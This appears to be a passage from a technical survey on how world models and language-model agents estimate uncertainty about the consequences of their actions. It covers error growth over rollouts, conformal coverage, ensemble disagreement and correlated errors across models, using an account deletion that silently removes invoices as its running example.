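| Familiar situation | 855 forecasts: the agent acts, and nothing goes wrong | 45 forecasts: no warning, as in the slippery zone |
| Unfamiliar situation | 60 forecasts: a needless warning, which can stall a robot | 40 forecasts: a useful warning, as with the jerked dustpan |

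Even a detector that identified every unfamiliar situation would miss 45 of the 85 wrong forecasts, and 60 of its 100 warnings would be about correct forecasts. Neither problem would lower its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which would be 1.

The account deletion can fall in either row. A database with an unusual design might trigger a warning for reasons unrelated to the cascade rule. But if an employee added the rule last week to a database that the agent has used for months, the deletion looks familiar unless the world model's input includes the definitions.

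### Comparing the forecast with what happened

Comparing forecasts with observations can reveal errors in familiar situations, but only after the agent has acted. For the car, one step in the slippery zone did little harm, and the resulting warning came in time to avoid the obstacle. This comparison, like the adaptive conformal radius, would respond too late to a single irreversible step such as the account deletion. Cao and Bansal call their method reactive and say it gives no formal safety guarantee.

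Observed error also includes differences that don't matter. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) compares how changed colours and wrong actions affect the error of several world models. For one model, DINO-WM, changing the colours in a still scene raised the error by 0.050, while reversing the action in a moving scene raised it by only 0.003. The moving scene still had the higher total error because its error was higher to begin with. A threshold on total error could therefore flag only the reversed action as surprising, while a threshold on the increase could flag only the colour change.

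An agent can focus on differences that matter to its task by predicting rewards as well. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a robot that compares its predicted observations and rewards with the actual ones. If either error leaves its normal range, the robot treats its environment as changed. Observation errors alone don't show whether the change affects the task, but rewards may be rare or arrive late.

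The agent must also be able to observe the part of the outcome that differs. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file can change a computer's state without producing informative output. The reply to the account deletion doesn't mention the invoices, so an observed error based on it would be zero.

### Tools that change behind the same description

Companies that run language-model agents usually don't know what was in the model's training data, so they can't compute the mean and covariance that the Mahalanobis distance requires. They could use records of their own past commands instead, but a command that is new to the company may have been common in the training data, and one the company uses often may have been rare there. Combinations of familiar parts are also hard to judge. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation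 Models* (2026) gives the example of a medical question that combines an unfamiliar group of patients, a recent guideline and a new task format.

Some detectors need no training data. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each choice of the next token as a classification, so it can apply out-of-distribution scores to a single answer without further training. It reports strong accuracy at detecting errors in reasoning tasks. But such a score depends only on the model and its text, so it can't reflect a change in a tool that the text doesn't mention.

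Tools can change in appearance, in behaviour or in both. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies only changes in appearance, such as renamed fields and outdated examples in a tool's description. These changes can make agents write faulty calls, but in the final runs with the main model, an automatic check could detect 65 of the 67 failures they caused.

Changes in a tool's behaviour are harder to notice. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for agents, points out that a changed tool or data format can break a skill that nobody has edited, and finds that current systems largely lack ways to detect such changes early. A detector that compares tool descriptions would flag a harmlessly renamed field, but it would miss a deletion tool that has started deleting linked records too if the tool's description stayed the same.

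Agents often fail to notice when a tool returns plausible but wrong data. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) calls this kind of error silent corruption and simulates it by, for example, changing a number by 20 to 60% while keeping the reply's format. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites Kraishan's finding that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agents, mostly built on older models, passed on average 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests for each type of fault in running a tool, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for faults in the data that a tool returned.

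Later replies may expose the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) separates runs by whether contradicting evidence appears in time, appears only after the error has affected the agent's actions, or never appears. An agent can sometimes arrange to get that evidence in time. Many databases let a user group commands into a transaction, whose changes become permanent only after a final confirmation. The agent could run the deletion inside a transaction, count the rows in every table, and undo everything if the counts differ from its forecast. This would save the invoices, but it wouldn't recall an email that the deletion had already triggered.

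## What happens to uncertainty over many imagined steps?

An agent that plans several steps ahead has to imagine the later steps before it has seen the results of the earlier ones. Suppose it plans to delete the old customer accounts and then email a reminder about every unpaid invoice. It wrongly predicts that the deletion will leave the invoices in place, so its second prediction starts from the wrong database state. The predicted number of reminders will be wrong even if the world model handles the email command perfectly.

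### How errors grow

For states that consist of numbers, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a limit on this growth. Suppose the model's error in a single step is never more than Δ, whatever the state and action, and one step of the dynamics multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. After n steps, the error is at most:

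Δ × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

The proof adds one step at a time. Each step multiplies the accumulated error by at most L, and the model adds a new error of at most Δ. With an error of 1 mm per step, the upper limit on the total error after 50 steps is 10 mm if L is 0.9, 50 mm if L is 1, and 1.16 m if L is 1.1. For deterministic linear dynamics, the error can reach this limit.

L can describe either the model or the real dynamics, and the theorem uses the smaller of the two. In the proof, Δ has to bound the model's error at the states the real system passes through if L describes the model, and at the imagined states if L describes the real dynamics. Before acting, an agent can check only the imagined states, for example by measuring ensemble disagreement there. Even if those checks are reliable, errors can still grow as fast as the real dynamics amplify them.

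The limit is of little use for databases. If one field determines whether a later command deletes a customer's records, an error in that field can lead to thousands of missing rows. Any L large enough to allow for this makes the limit too large to help.

### Carrying uncertainty forward

L is rarely known, so a planner may instead run many copies of a rollout through an ensemble and measure how far they spread. In PETS, the planner by Chua and colleagues, each copy can keep one ensemble member for the whole rollout or switch to a randomly chosen member at every step.

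The estimated uncertainty can depend heavily on whether each simulated copy of the robot keeps one model throughout or switches models at random at each step. Suppose five models predict that a robot will drift sideways by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 mm per step. After 50 steps, copies that each keep one model end up between −100 and 100 mm, with a standard deviation of 71 mm. Copies that switch models have a standard deviation of only 10 mm, because drifts in opposite directions mostly cancel. If one of the models is right, the real drift is the same at every step, so 71 mm is the better estimate. Switching gives too small an estimate because it treats uncertainty about which model is right as random variation from step to step.

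Moment matching replaces the copies after each step with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance. This loses track of which copy came from which member, so in the drift example it also gives 10 mm. It also merges distinct outcomes. If a cup stays on an 80 cm table in half the copies and falls to the floor in the other half, the next step starts from a bell curve centred on 40 cm, where nothing supports the cup.

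Such choices seem to matter in practice. In Singh's experiment with the four-legged robot, the ensemble members' disagreement was closer to the size of the error when each member continued from its own predictions instead of the average.

A planner can also cut a rollout short. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites MOReL as a method that stops imagined rollouts when ensemble members disagree, and cites other methods that shorten rollouts or give uncertain ones less weight. Many methods use short rollouts whether or not they measure uncertainty, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one reason, which is that errors grow over the course of a rollout.

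A threshold on the disagreement at each step can miss errors that build up slowly. In the drift example, the standard deviation of the five predictions is 1.4 mm at every step, so a threshold of 2 mm would never end the rollout, even though the members' predictions end up as much as 200 mm apart. A threshold on the spread of the whole rollouts would catch this. Ending a rollout early also leaves the agent without a forecast for later steps. If the rollout ends at step 20, a plan that does damage at step 40 looks as good as a harmless one.

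### Covering every step at once

Conformal prediction can give a radius for each step of a rollout, but a guarantee for each step is much weaker than a guarantee for all of them together. If each of 50 steps has 99% coverage, then by the union bound the chance of at least one miss is at most 50 × 1% = 50%. The whole trajectory is therefore guaranteed only a 50% chance of staying inside its prediction sets.

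If uncertainty estimates have 99% coverage at each of 50 steps and misses are independent, coverage of the whole trajectory is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In a rollout, misses tend to occur together because an error at one step carries over to the next. Coverage of the whole trajectory could therefore be as high as 99%, but this isn't guaranteed.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) corrects for this by dividing the allowed miss rate evenly among the steps. For 90% coverage over 50 steps, the 10% miss rate becomes 0.2% per step, so each step needs 99.8% coverage. A finite radius then requires at least 499 calibration trajectories, and with exactly 499, the radius at each step is the largest error seen at that step. Each calibration case has to be a whole trajectory, because the steps of one trajectory depend on each other and are not exchangeable.

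Scoring each trajectory by its largest error avoids dividing the allowed misses among the steps. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) gives a short proof. A trajectory stays within a given radius at every step exactly when its largest error does, and if the trajectories are exchangeable, so are their largest errors. The usual procedure therefore applies to the largest errors. For 90% coverage of the whole trajectory, a finite radius requires 9 calibration trajectories instead of 499. With 99, the radius is the 90th smallest of the largest errors. KnowNo similarly scored a task by the lowest probability at any step.

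Errors usually grow along a rollout, so a single radius wide enough for step 50 is far too wide for step 1. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) multiply each step's error by a weight before taking the largest, then divide the calibrated value by each step's weight to get that step's radius. They choose the weights on a separate set of trajectories to make the calibrated value as small as possible. For predictions of pedestrians' paths and a fighter jet's altitude, this gave much smaller regions than dividing the allowed miss rate among the steps.

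*Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) divides each prediction error by a scale for the moment it occurs. If the scale is 1 cm at step 1 and 20 cm at step 50, and the calibrated multiplier is 2.5, the radius of the prediction region grows from 2.5 cm to 50 cm. The paper also covers moments between recordings by allowing for how far the system could have moved between that moment and the nearest recording.

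Coverage of whole trajectories still depends on new trajectories coming from the same policy as the calibration ones. It also treats a rollout with one brief miss the same as one that is wrong throughout.

### When disagreement falls but the error grows

Methods that measure spread work only if the spread grows with the error. Berger and colleagues tested this for Dreamer-type world models, which compress camera images into latent states and train a policy on imagined rollouts of those states. They trained five models on each of four simulated control tasks. For each model, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest to represent familiar and unfamiliar situations.

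From each start, they ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps, then carried out the same actions in the true simulator. They used a decoder to turn the latent states into body positions and measured how far the imagined positions were from those in the simulator.

When the model received a new image at every step, the gap stayed small from familiar starts and shrank from unfamiliar ones as the images corrected the model. Without new images, the gap grew in both cases, but disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, while from unfamiliar ones it began high and quickly fell to the same low level.

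Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model pulling imagined states back towards those that were common in training. When they projected the latent states onto two dimensions, rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the usual paths, though they describe this evidence as qualitative. An ensemble that directly predicted the positions and speeds of a similar robot became unstable instead, and disagreement among its members rose with its error.

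The proof by Asadi and colleagues shows how an ensemble's members can disagree little while the gap between the imagined and real states grows. Once the imagined states are familiar, the model's error in each further step may be small, and the members may be right to agree. But the errors from earlier steps remain, and the real dynamics can amplify them.

The imagined rollouts were also too optimistic. With 1,000 random starts for each model, they systematically predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator, but predictions that used new images were accurate. A likely reason for the optimism is that the familiar states were mostly ones that a good policy visits. A robot could be falling over in the simulator while its imagined rollout returns to a steady run.

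These results cover one family of models, and the decoder adds some error to the measured gap. Still, they show the limits of an obvious remedy, which is to use the highest disagreement so far as the score for the rest of the rollout. That would preserve the warning after an unfamiliar start, but it wouldn't help after a familiar start, where there was no warning. Berger and colleagues suspect that the solution requires changing how the latent states work, not only improving the uncertainty estimates.

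### Multiplying trust along the rollout

Wen and colleagues take a different approach with LucidWM, which estimates how much experience supports each imagined transition. It works with world models whose latent state is a set of categorical variables, for example 32 variables with 32 possible values each. For each variable, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for every value. If S is the total evidence and W is a constant, usually 2, the doubt is:

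u = W / (W + S)

Evidence of 6, 2 and 0 for three values gives a doubt of 0.2, while evidence of 60, 20 and 0, in the same proportions, gives a doubt of only 0.02. A standard Dreamer model in effect has a doubt of 0.01 for every transition, including those absent from its training data. LucidWM penalizes evidence during training so that it should remain only where observed transitions support it.

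The trust in a step is (1 − u) / (1 − 0.01), where u is now the average doubt over all the variables. The trust in a rollout is the product of the trust in its steps. Suppose the doubt is 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 at all the others. The trust in each of those two steps is 0.61, so the trust in the rollout falls to 0.37 at step 4 and stays there. A score based only on the current step would return to normal at step 5, as disagreement did in Berger and colleagues' rollouts. During training, as trust falls, LucidWM relies less on imagined rewards and more on a separate network's estimate of how good the current state is.

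Wen and colleagues compared LucidWM with 17 other scores across two tests, using 11 of them in each. In the first test, they trained an agent in a maze with one room sealed, then opened the door to that room. The table gives the AUROC for telling views of the new room from familiar ones.

| World model | LucidWM | Best of the other scores | Entropy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
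| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Many of the other scores had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning that they tended to indicate that the new room was more familiar than the rest of the maze. Disagreement among three separately trained DreamerV3 models, for example, had an AUROC of 0.21. The new room had the same kind of walls as the others, so the models made confident predictions about it.

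For the second test, Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. LucidWM's uncertainty score rose in all 16 combinations of model and task, by factors of 1.15 to 5.62, more than any other score. But measuring the rise as a factor favours scores that start near zero. A score that rose by a factor of only 1.1, from 100 to 110, might still separate the two kinds of rollout perfectly.

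A trust score helps a planner if the least trusted steps are also the most wrong. On one task, dropping the least trusted fifth of imagined steps lowered the average error of the rest by 32%, while using each step's individual doubt instead lowered it by 19%. Across three tasks, however, dropping the latest steps worked as well as using trust. To remove the effect of depth, Wen and colleagues compared only steps at the same depth. Averaged over ten runs, trust then lowered the error by 11.0%, doubt by 6.8% and entropy by 3.6%. Trust therefore gives some information about error beyond the step number, but not a great deal.

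The evidence that trust improves decisions is also modest. In the most striking example, which was a single run, an agent that turned back when its uncertainty stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. In Crafter, a survival game, an agent used trust to choose among eight imagined futures at every step. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, average deaths per run fell from 4.08 to 3.80.

The theory behind LucidWM treats each combination of state and action separately, whereas a neural network shares its parameters among all of them. Evidence from one transition can therefore lower the doubt about another that the model has never been trained on. Trust is not a probability, so a value of 0.37 doesn't mean a 37% chance that the rollout is right. If the doubt is at its minimum at every step, trust stays at 1 however long the rollout is, even though small errors can still build up. Like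 other measures of familiarity, trust doesn't show whether the consequences of a familiar action have changed.

### Adding up uncertainty or looking things up

For a language-model agent, a rollout consists of actions and replies in text, and most of the research concerns real runs rather than imagined ones. Oh and colleagues write the uncertainty U of a whole run as a sum:

U(run) = U(request) + Σ [U(action) + U(reply)]

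This is an exact identity if U is entropy and each term is conditional on what came before. Every term is at least zero, so the total never decreases as the run gets longer.

This makes the total a poor guide to risk. Suppose an agent gives a 50% chance to the database having a cascade rule, and it will see a full log of changes after the deletion. If it deletes the accounts at once, the log adds 1 bit of uncertainty. If it reads the definitions first, they add 1 bit and the log adds nothing. The total is the same, but in the second case the agent knows what the deletion will do before it acts. To judge risk, the agent needs to know how much uncertainty remains about an action just before taking it.

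Oh and colleagues tested whether simple averages could predict if an agent's run would succeed or fail on τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 both attempted 114 tasks for a shop and 114 for a phone company, once per task. The average negative log-probability of the agent's tokens, the average entropy of its token probabilities, and its average stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. In the phone company tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so an agent's growing confidence did not indicate that it was succeeding.

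They propose lowering the total uncertainty when the agent gathers information. A language model would first judge whether each action asks for information and whether it is consistent with the facts so far. If both are true, the turn would lower the total by the amount of information in the reply. Otherwise, it would raise the total as before. They have not tested this proposal.

Their formula counts only what a reply reveals about the user's original request. This works for an agent that asks which accounts to delete. But a database's definitions reveal almost nothing about the request, so the formula would assign little value to reading them, even though they determine whether the deletion is safe. To warn of harmful mispredictions, it would have to measure information about the action's consequences instead.

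Another approach is to track which earlier steps a new step depends on. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, do this with a method called RUPA. It links each step to related steps among those just before it, such as a similar tool call or a reply with an error message. It finds the links by comparing texts and looking for words such as "instead" or "failed". The score of a step is:

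R = U + 0.7 G + 0.3 M

Here U is the step's own uncertainty, G is an average of the linked steps' scores that gives more weight to strong and recent links, and M is an average of all earlier scores that gives less weight to older ones. Each type of link has a fixed strength, such as 0.95 for a repeated action and 0.35 for a step that only came just before. The researchers chose these settings from training runs, without using information about which runs succeeded.

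RUPA was tested with six open models on τ²-bench, command-line tasks and general research questions. Its average AUROC for predicting failure across the three ranged from 0.577 to 0.861, and was higher than that of all five alternatives for every model. Most of the gains were small, such as from 0.694 to 0.718 for MiniMax-M2.7. On τ²-bench alone, a method called UProp scored higher than RUPA for two models, including GPT-OSS-120B (0.716 compared with 0.577). Replacing the links with random ones lowered RUPA's average for MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.718 to 0.681, so the links carry some information.

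The score also helped agents choose actions. At each step, the agent sampled several candidate actions and took the one with the lowest score. On the command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 21.3% of the time with this method, compared with 10.5% when it chose randomly among the candidates.

RUPA has no term for information gained, so a useful lookup can lower later scores only by bringing down the averages. U rises when a tool's reply shows visible signs of trouble, such as an error, an empty result or conflicting feedback. The reply "DELETE 1240" contains none of these, so losing the invoices would not raise the score of any later step.

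New evidence has a more direct effect in the method of Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*. Instead of a single score, one step passes the next a list of possible answers, each with a weight and a vector of information from the model's activations. When new evidence arrives, the weight of answer i becomes proportional to:

((1 − α) bᵢ + α pᵢ) × exp(ρᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the inherited weight, pᵢ is the probability based on the new evidence, and α sets the balance between them. The last factor is a learned correction. Suppose an agent assigns 90% to "only the accounts" and 10% to "the accounts and their invoices", and then reads the definitions. If α is 0 and only the second answer gets a correction, of 5, its share rises to 94%.

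Shi and colleagues tested LProp on four sets of questions with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations, such as 0.80 against 0.70 for the next best method on yes/no questions with Qwen3-8B. It also gave more accurate answers, because it could correct early mistakes. But none of the tests involved taking actions. LProp also keeps the same list of possible answers after the first step, with one category for everything not listed. If the agent did not think of the invoices at the start, reading about the cascade rule could at most move weight into that category. The agent would know that its forecast was doubtful, but the list would still not include the loss of the invoices.

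## Why can several estimates agree on the same wrong prediction?

Suppose five world models forecast how many rows the account deletion will remove from the whole database. They predict 1,238, 1,240, 1,240, 1,240 and 1,242. The command removes 3,720 rows, because it also deletes each account's two invoices. The forecasts have a standard deviation of only 1.3 rows, but their average is off by 2,480. All five models left out the invoices, so comparing their forecasts doesn't reveal the error.

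### Shared and individual error

The error of model j is the sum of a shared error, which all the models have in common, and an individual error:

e_j = c + u_j

In the example, the shared error c is −2,480 and the individual errors run from −2 to 2. Averaging the forecasts shrinks the individual errors, because positive and negative ones partly cancel, but leaves c unchanged. Subtracting the average from each forecast to measure disagreement removes c, so the measured disagreement depends only on the individual errors.

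Suppose that over many cases each model's error has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. If the shared and individual errors are independent, the shared error has a variance of ρσ² and each individual error a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². With J models, the expected values are:

Disagreement (variance of the forecasts) = (1 − 1/J)(1 − ρ)σ²

Squared error of the average forecast = (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)σ²

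For five models and σ² = 1, this gives:

| Correlation between the models' errors | Disagreement | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The models' disagreement, which is meant to warn of error, shrinks as the error of their average grows. The two numbers in each row add up to 1 because, for any set of forecasts, the models' average squared error equals the squared error of their average plus their disagreement. So if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one with less disagreement has the worse average. Adding models barely helps when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.9, going from five models to 100 lowers the squared error of the average from 0.92 to 0.901.

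Disagreement can still rank errors well if shared and individual errors grow together, as it did in several of the robotics experiments. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 everywhere but σ² rises from 1 in familiar situations to 4 in unfamiliar ones, disagreement rises from 0.4 to 1.6 and the squared error of the average rises from 0.6 to 2.4. The ranking fails when only the shared error grows, as happens when the models first encounter a cascade rule.

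### Why the models' outputs are not enough

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this result for language models that grade answers. It also proves that no statistic computed only from the graders' scores can reveal the shared error. If every answer were better by some amount h, and every grader's error were lower by the same h, the scores would be identical. Similarly, the five forecasts above are equally consistent with a database that has no cascade rule, where they are nearly perfect, and one that has the rule, where they miss 2,480 invoices. To tell which database it is dealing with, the agent needs evidence from outside the models, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor.

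Measuring each model's error as its distance from a noisy anchor adds the same noise to every measurement, which looks like shared error. For example, if five models have uncorrelated errors and their average forecast has a squared error of 0.2, anchor noise with a variance of 0.5 would make that squared error seem to be 0.7. Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two anchors. It multiplies the error measured against one anchor by the error measured against the other, then averages over many cases. The noise cancels if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors.

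That independence is hard to get. The database's reply, "DELETE 1240", would be a bad anchor because it leaves out the same invoices as the forecasts, so the measured shared error would be zero. Using other AI models as anchors is also risky. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned graders from different model families and found that the graders' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended requests. They recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate grader.

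### Where shared errors come from

Models trained on the same data have the same gaps, which is why the ensemble in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone agreed on the wrong speed. Different random starting weights lead to somewhat different mistakes, but models that start from the same pretrained network may differ less. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) found that pairs of trained networks made the same mistakes more often when their weights could be blended without raising the loss. Earlier work cited in that paper found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to have this property. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Afrin and Shihab, similarly found that differences introduced before fine-tuning helped an ensemble more than differences introduced only during it.

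Architecture matters most when the members share layers. In Singh's world model for the four-legged robot, any error in the shared layers affected all five members.

The training objective can also favour the same mistake in every model. World models usually learn to predict what happens next in a recording, and that objective does not separate what the action caused from what happened at the same time. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) tested this in a simulated system with four objects and three irrelevant variables. During training, a hidden factor made the irrelevant variables correlate with the action at 0.95. One model had to select the single variable that each action affects directly, and it selected an irrelevant one in every test case. Five models trained on those recordings would all be trained on the same misleading correlation.

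A variable missing from the input, such as the table definitions, has a similar effect, because every model has to guess without it.

Models can also make the same error from the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three language models that had to settle a bet on whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Their sources put the cuts in one version of the bill at about $625 billion and indicated that another version would add more than $200 billion. All three models inferred that the total would probably pass the threshold. But no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law, so all three gave the wrong answer, and a majority vote couldn't correct it.

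### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture.

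Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Across 130 models, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The paper's similarity measure, CAPA, corrects for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible difference. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes less similar.

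Models also make the same mistakes on questions that need specialized knowledge. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models with the group's average accuracy of about 75% erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, so including weak models doesn't explain the vote's poor result. Some of the shared failures came from missing information, since several of the hardest questions referred to a document the models didn't receive or to a recent court ruling.

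Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with that correlation could not raise this number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators in 90.9% of cases, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

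Pairwise correlations can also hide how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. If all three are fully independent, they fail together in 12.5% of cases. But if the third model is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together in 25% of cases, even though every pair still has a correlation of zero. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but programming tasks also showed an excess.

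Forecasts of real events are closer to consequence predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about events that had since been decided. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation doesn't reflect a shared mistake. If two forecasters correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance, their errors have a correlation of 1 because both are measured against the same results.

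Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate how much false knowledge the models share. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) examined which questions models tend to get wrong together. Much of the pattern across models came from their preference for certain answer letters, and little of it remained after rotating the order of the options. The paper also recommends using a separate random seed for every sampled answer, because reusing seeds can create a similar false pattern.

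### When wrong answers scatter

Models can all be wrong without agreeing. If five models give five different wrong answers, a vote may fail, but their disagreement is still a warning sign. Chen's 5.2% figure includes every problem that all the models got wrong, whether or not their answers matched.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how often a panel of models from different companies all gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, but it happened on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions from a broad test with up to ten options. On 30 of the competition problems, selecting answers by agreement between different models gave a correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 37% for a majority vote among 12 samples from a single model. Wrong answers to such problems tend to differ from one another, so an answer that several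 models share is more likely to be correct.

In Liu's simplest formula, the chance that a panel of M models agrees on a wrong answer is the chance that all of them are wrong, multiplied by s^M, where s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most attractive wrong answer. Suppose there are four models, and all four are wrong on the same 10% of commands. If s is 0.3, they agree on a wrong answer for fewer than one command in 1,000. If s is 0.95, they do so for about 81 in 1,000.

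Different models are probably more likely to agree on a wrong prediction about side effects than on a wrong running time. Their running time estimates can be wrong by different amounts, but models that overlook different rules would still all predict that nothing else will change. Agreement among different models is therefore weaker evidence that they haven't missed a side effect than that a predicted number is right.

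### Comparing two actions

*Wrong Together* found that disagreement among six language models detected errors in differences between the populations of 12 countries better than errors in single estimates. The likely reason is that a shared error matters less if it affects both sides of a comparison equally. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and about 65% of this shared variance was the same for every country, so it cancelled when countries were compared. The other 42% of the variance differed between models, and only that part can produce disagreement.

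An agent can use the same idea by using its world models to predict how the outcomes of two actions will differ. Suppose a company's server is slower than those in the training data, so all the models predict running times that are 30 seconds too short. The error cancels when the agent compares two commands, so the predicted difference in their running times will be right.

An error that depends on the action doesn't cancel in this way. If the agent compares deleting the accounts with marking them as inactive, only the forecast for the deletion omits the 2,480 invoices, so the predicted difference is also wrong by 2,480. If it compares deleting all 1,240 accounts with deleting only the oldest 1,000, the forecasts omit 2,480 and 2,000 invoices, so most of the error cancels. The agent can then rank the two commands correctly, but it can't tell from the comparison whether either is acceptable,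 and even the smaller deletion would destroy 2,000 invoices.

In *Wrong Together*, large errors remained even after the cancellation. The average error was 16.6 percentage points for differences and 19.9 for single estimates. *Wrong Together* also simulated sending the 20% of differences with the most disagreement to human researchers. Of the remaining differences that could be clearly judged, 55% were still off by more than ten percentage points. The models may also share an error in the difference itself, as all five of Vakalis's models did when they underestimated the size of an action's effect.

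Resani and Shi save the full state of a simulator, run it from that state once with an action and once with a reference action (usually doing nothing), and train a world model to predict the difference between the two outcomes. Anything that adds the same amount to both outcomes cancels exactly, but a factor that changes the action's effect does not. For one world model, this lowered the error in predicted effects by 28% compared with training on the same runs without comparing them. Training from scratch this way made the model's ordinary forecasts less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not. The method requires a system that can be returned to an earlier state, such as a copy of a database.

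### What reduces the shared error

Averaging over more random seeds, or more samples from one language model, mainly reduces the errors that the estimates don't share. More data helps only if it contains what the models are missing. Training each of the five models on a different random portion of the company's past commands would make their forecasts differ more, but if none of those commands set off a cascade, all five would still leave out the invoices. A few hundred recorded cascades from other databases would do more to reduce the shared error.

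Using models from different families helps somewhat. In a set of mixed tasks, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. By the earlier formula, this would lower the squared error of a five-model average only from 0.62 to 0.57. Chen concludes that the gains come from models that fail on different questions, so a company should choose models by their failures on its own past commands. It would need many commands, because even if the models never fail together in 100 tests, the true rate of joint failure could still be about 3%.

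Giving the models different information can do more to reveal a shared error than changing the models. Suppose one of the five reads the table definitions and predicts 3,720 deleted rows, while the others still predict about 1,240. The standard deviation of the forecasts rises from 1.3 rows to about 990. But a majority vote would discard the only correct forecast, just as voting discarded correct answers in the test on Colombian law. The agent should instead find out why one forecast differs. If it can read the definitions, it would do better to give them to every model.

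Executable tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the models have learned. In the trial deletion described earlier, for example, the agent counts the rows in every table and can undo the changes. The test must still check the right tables. A language model that leaves invoices out of its forecast may also write a test that counts only accounts. A standard check that compares all the tables, whatever the forecast, avoids this problem. A test run on a copy of the database can still miss the effects of rules that the copy lacks.

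Real observations can also correct a shared error without changing how much the models disagree. *Wrong Together* used human answers from seven countries to estimate the models' shared error on each question, then subtracted it from the estimates for five other countries. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129. Disagreement stayed the same because the correction moved all the models' estimates by the same amount. Corrections from unrelated questions made the estimates worse.

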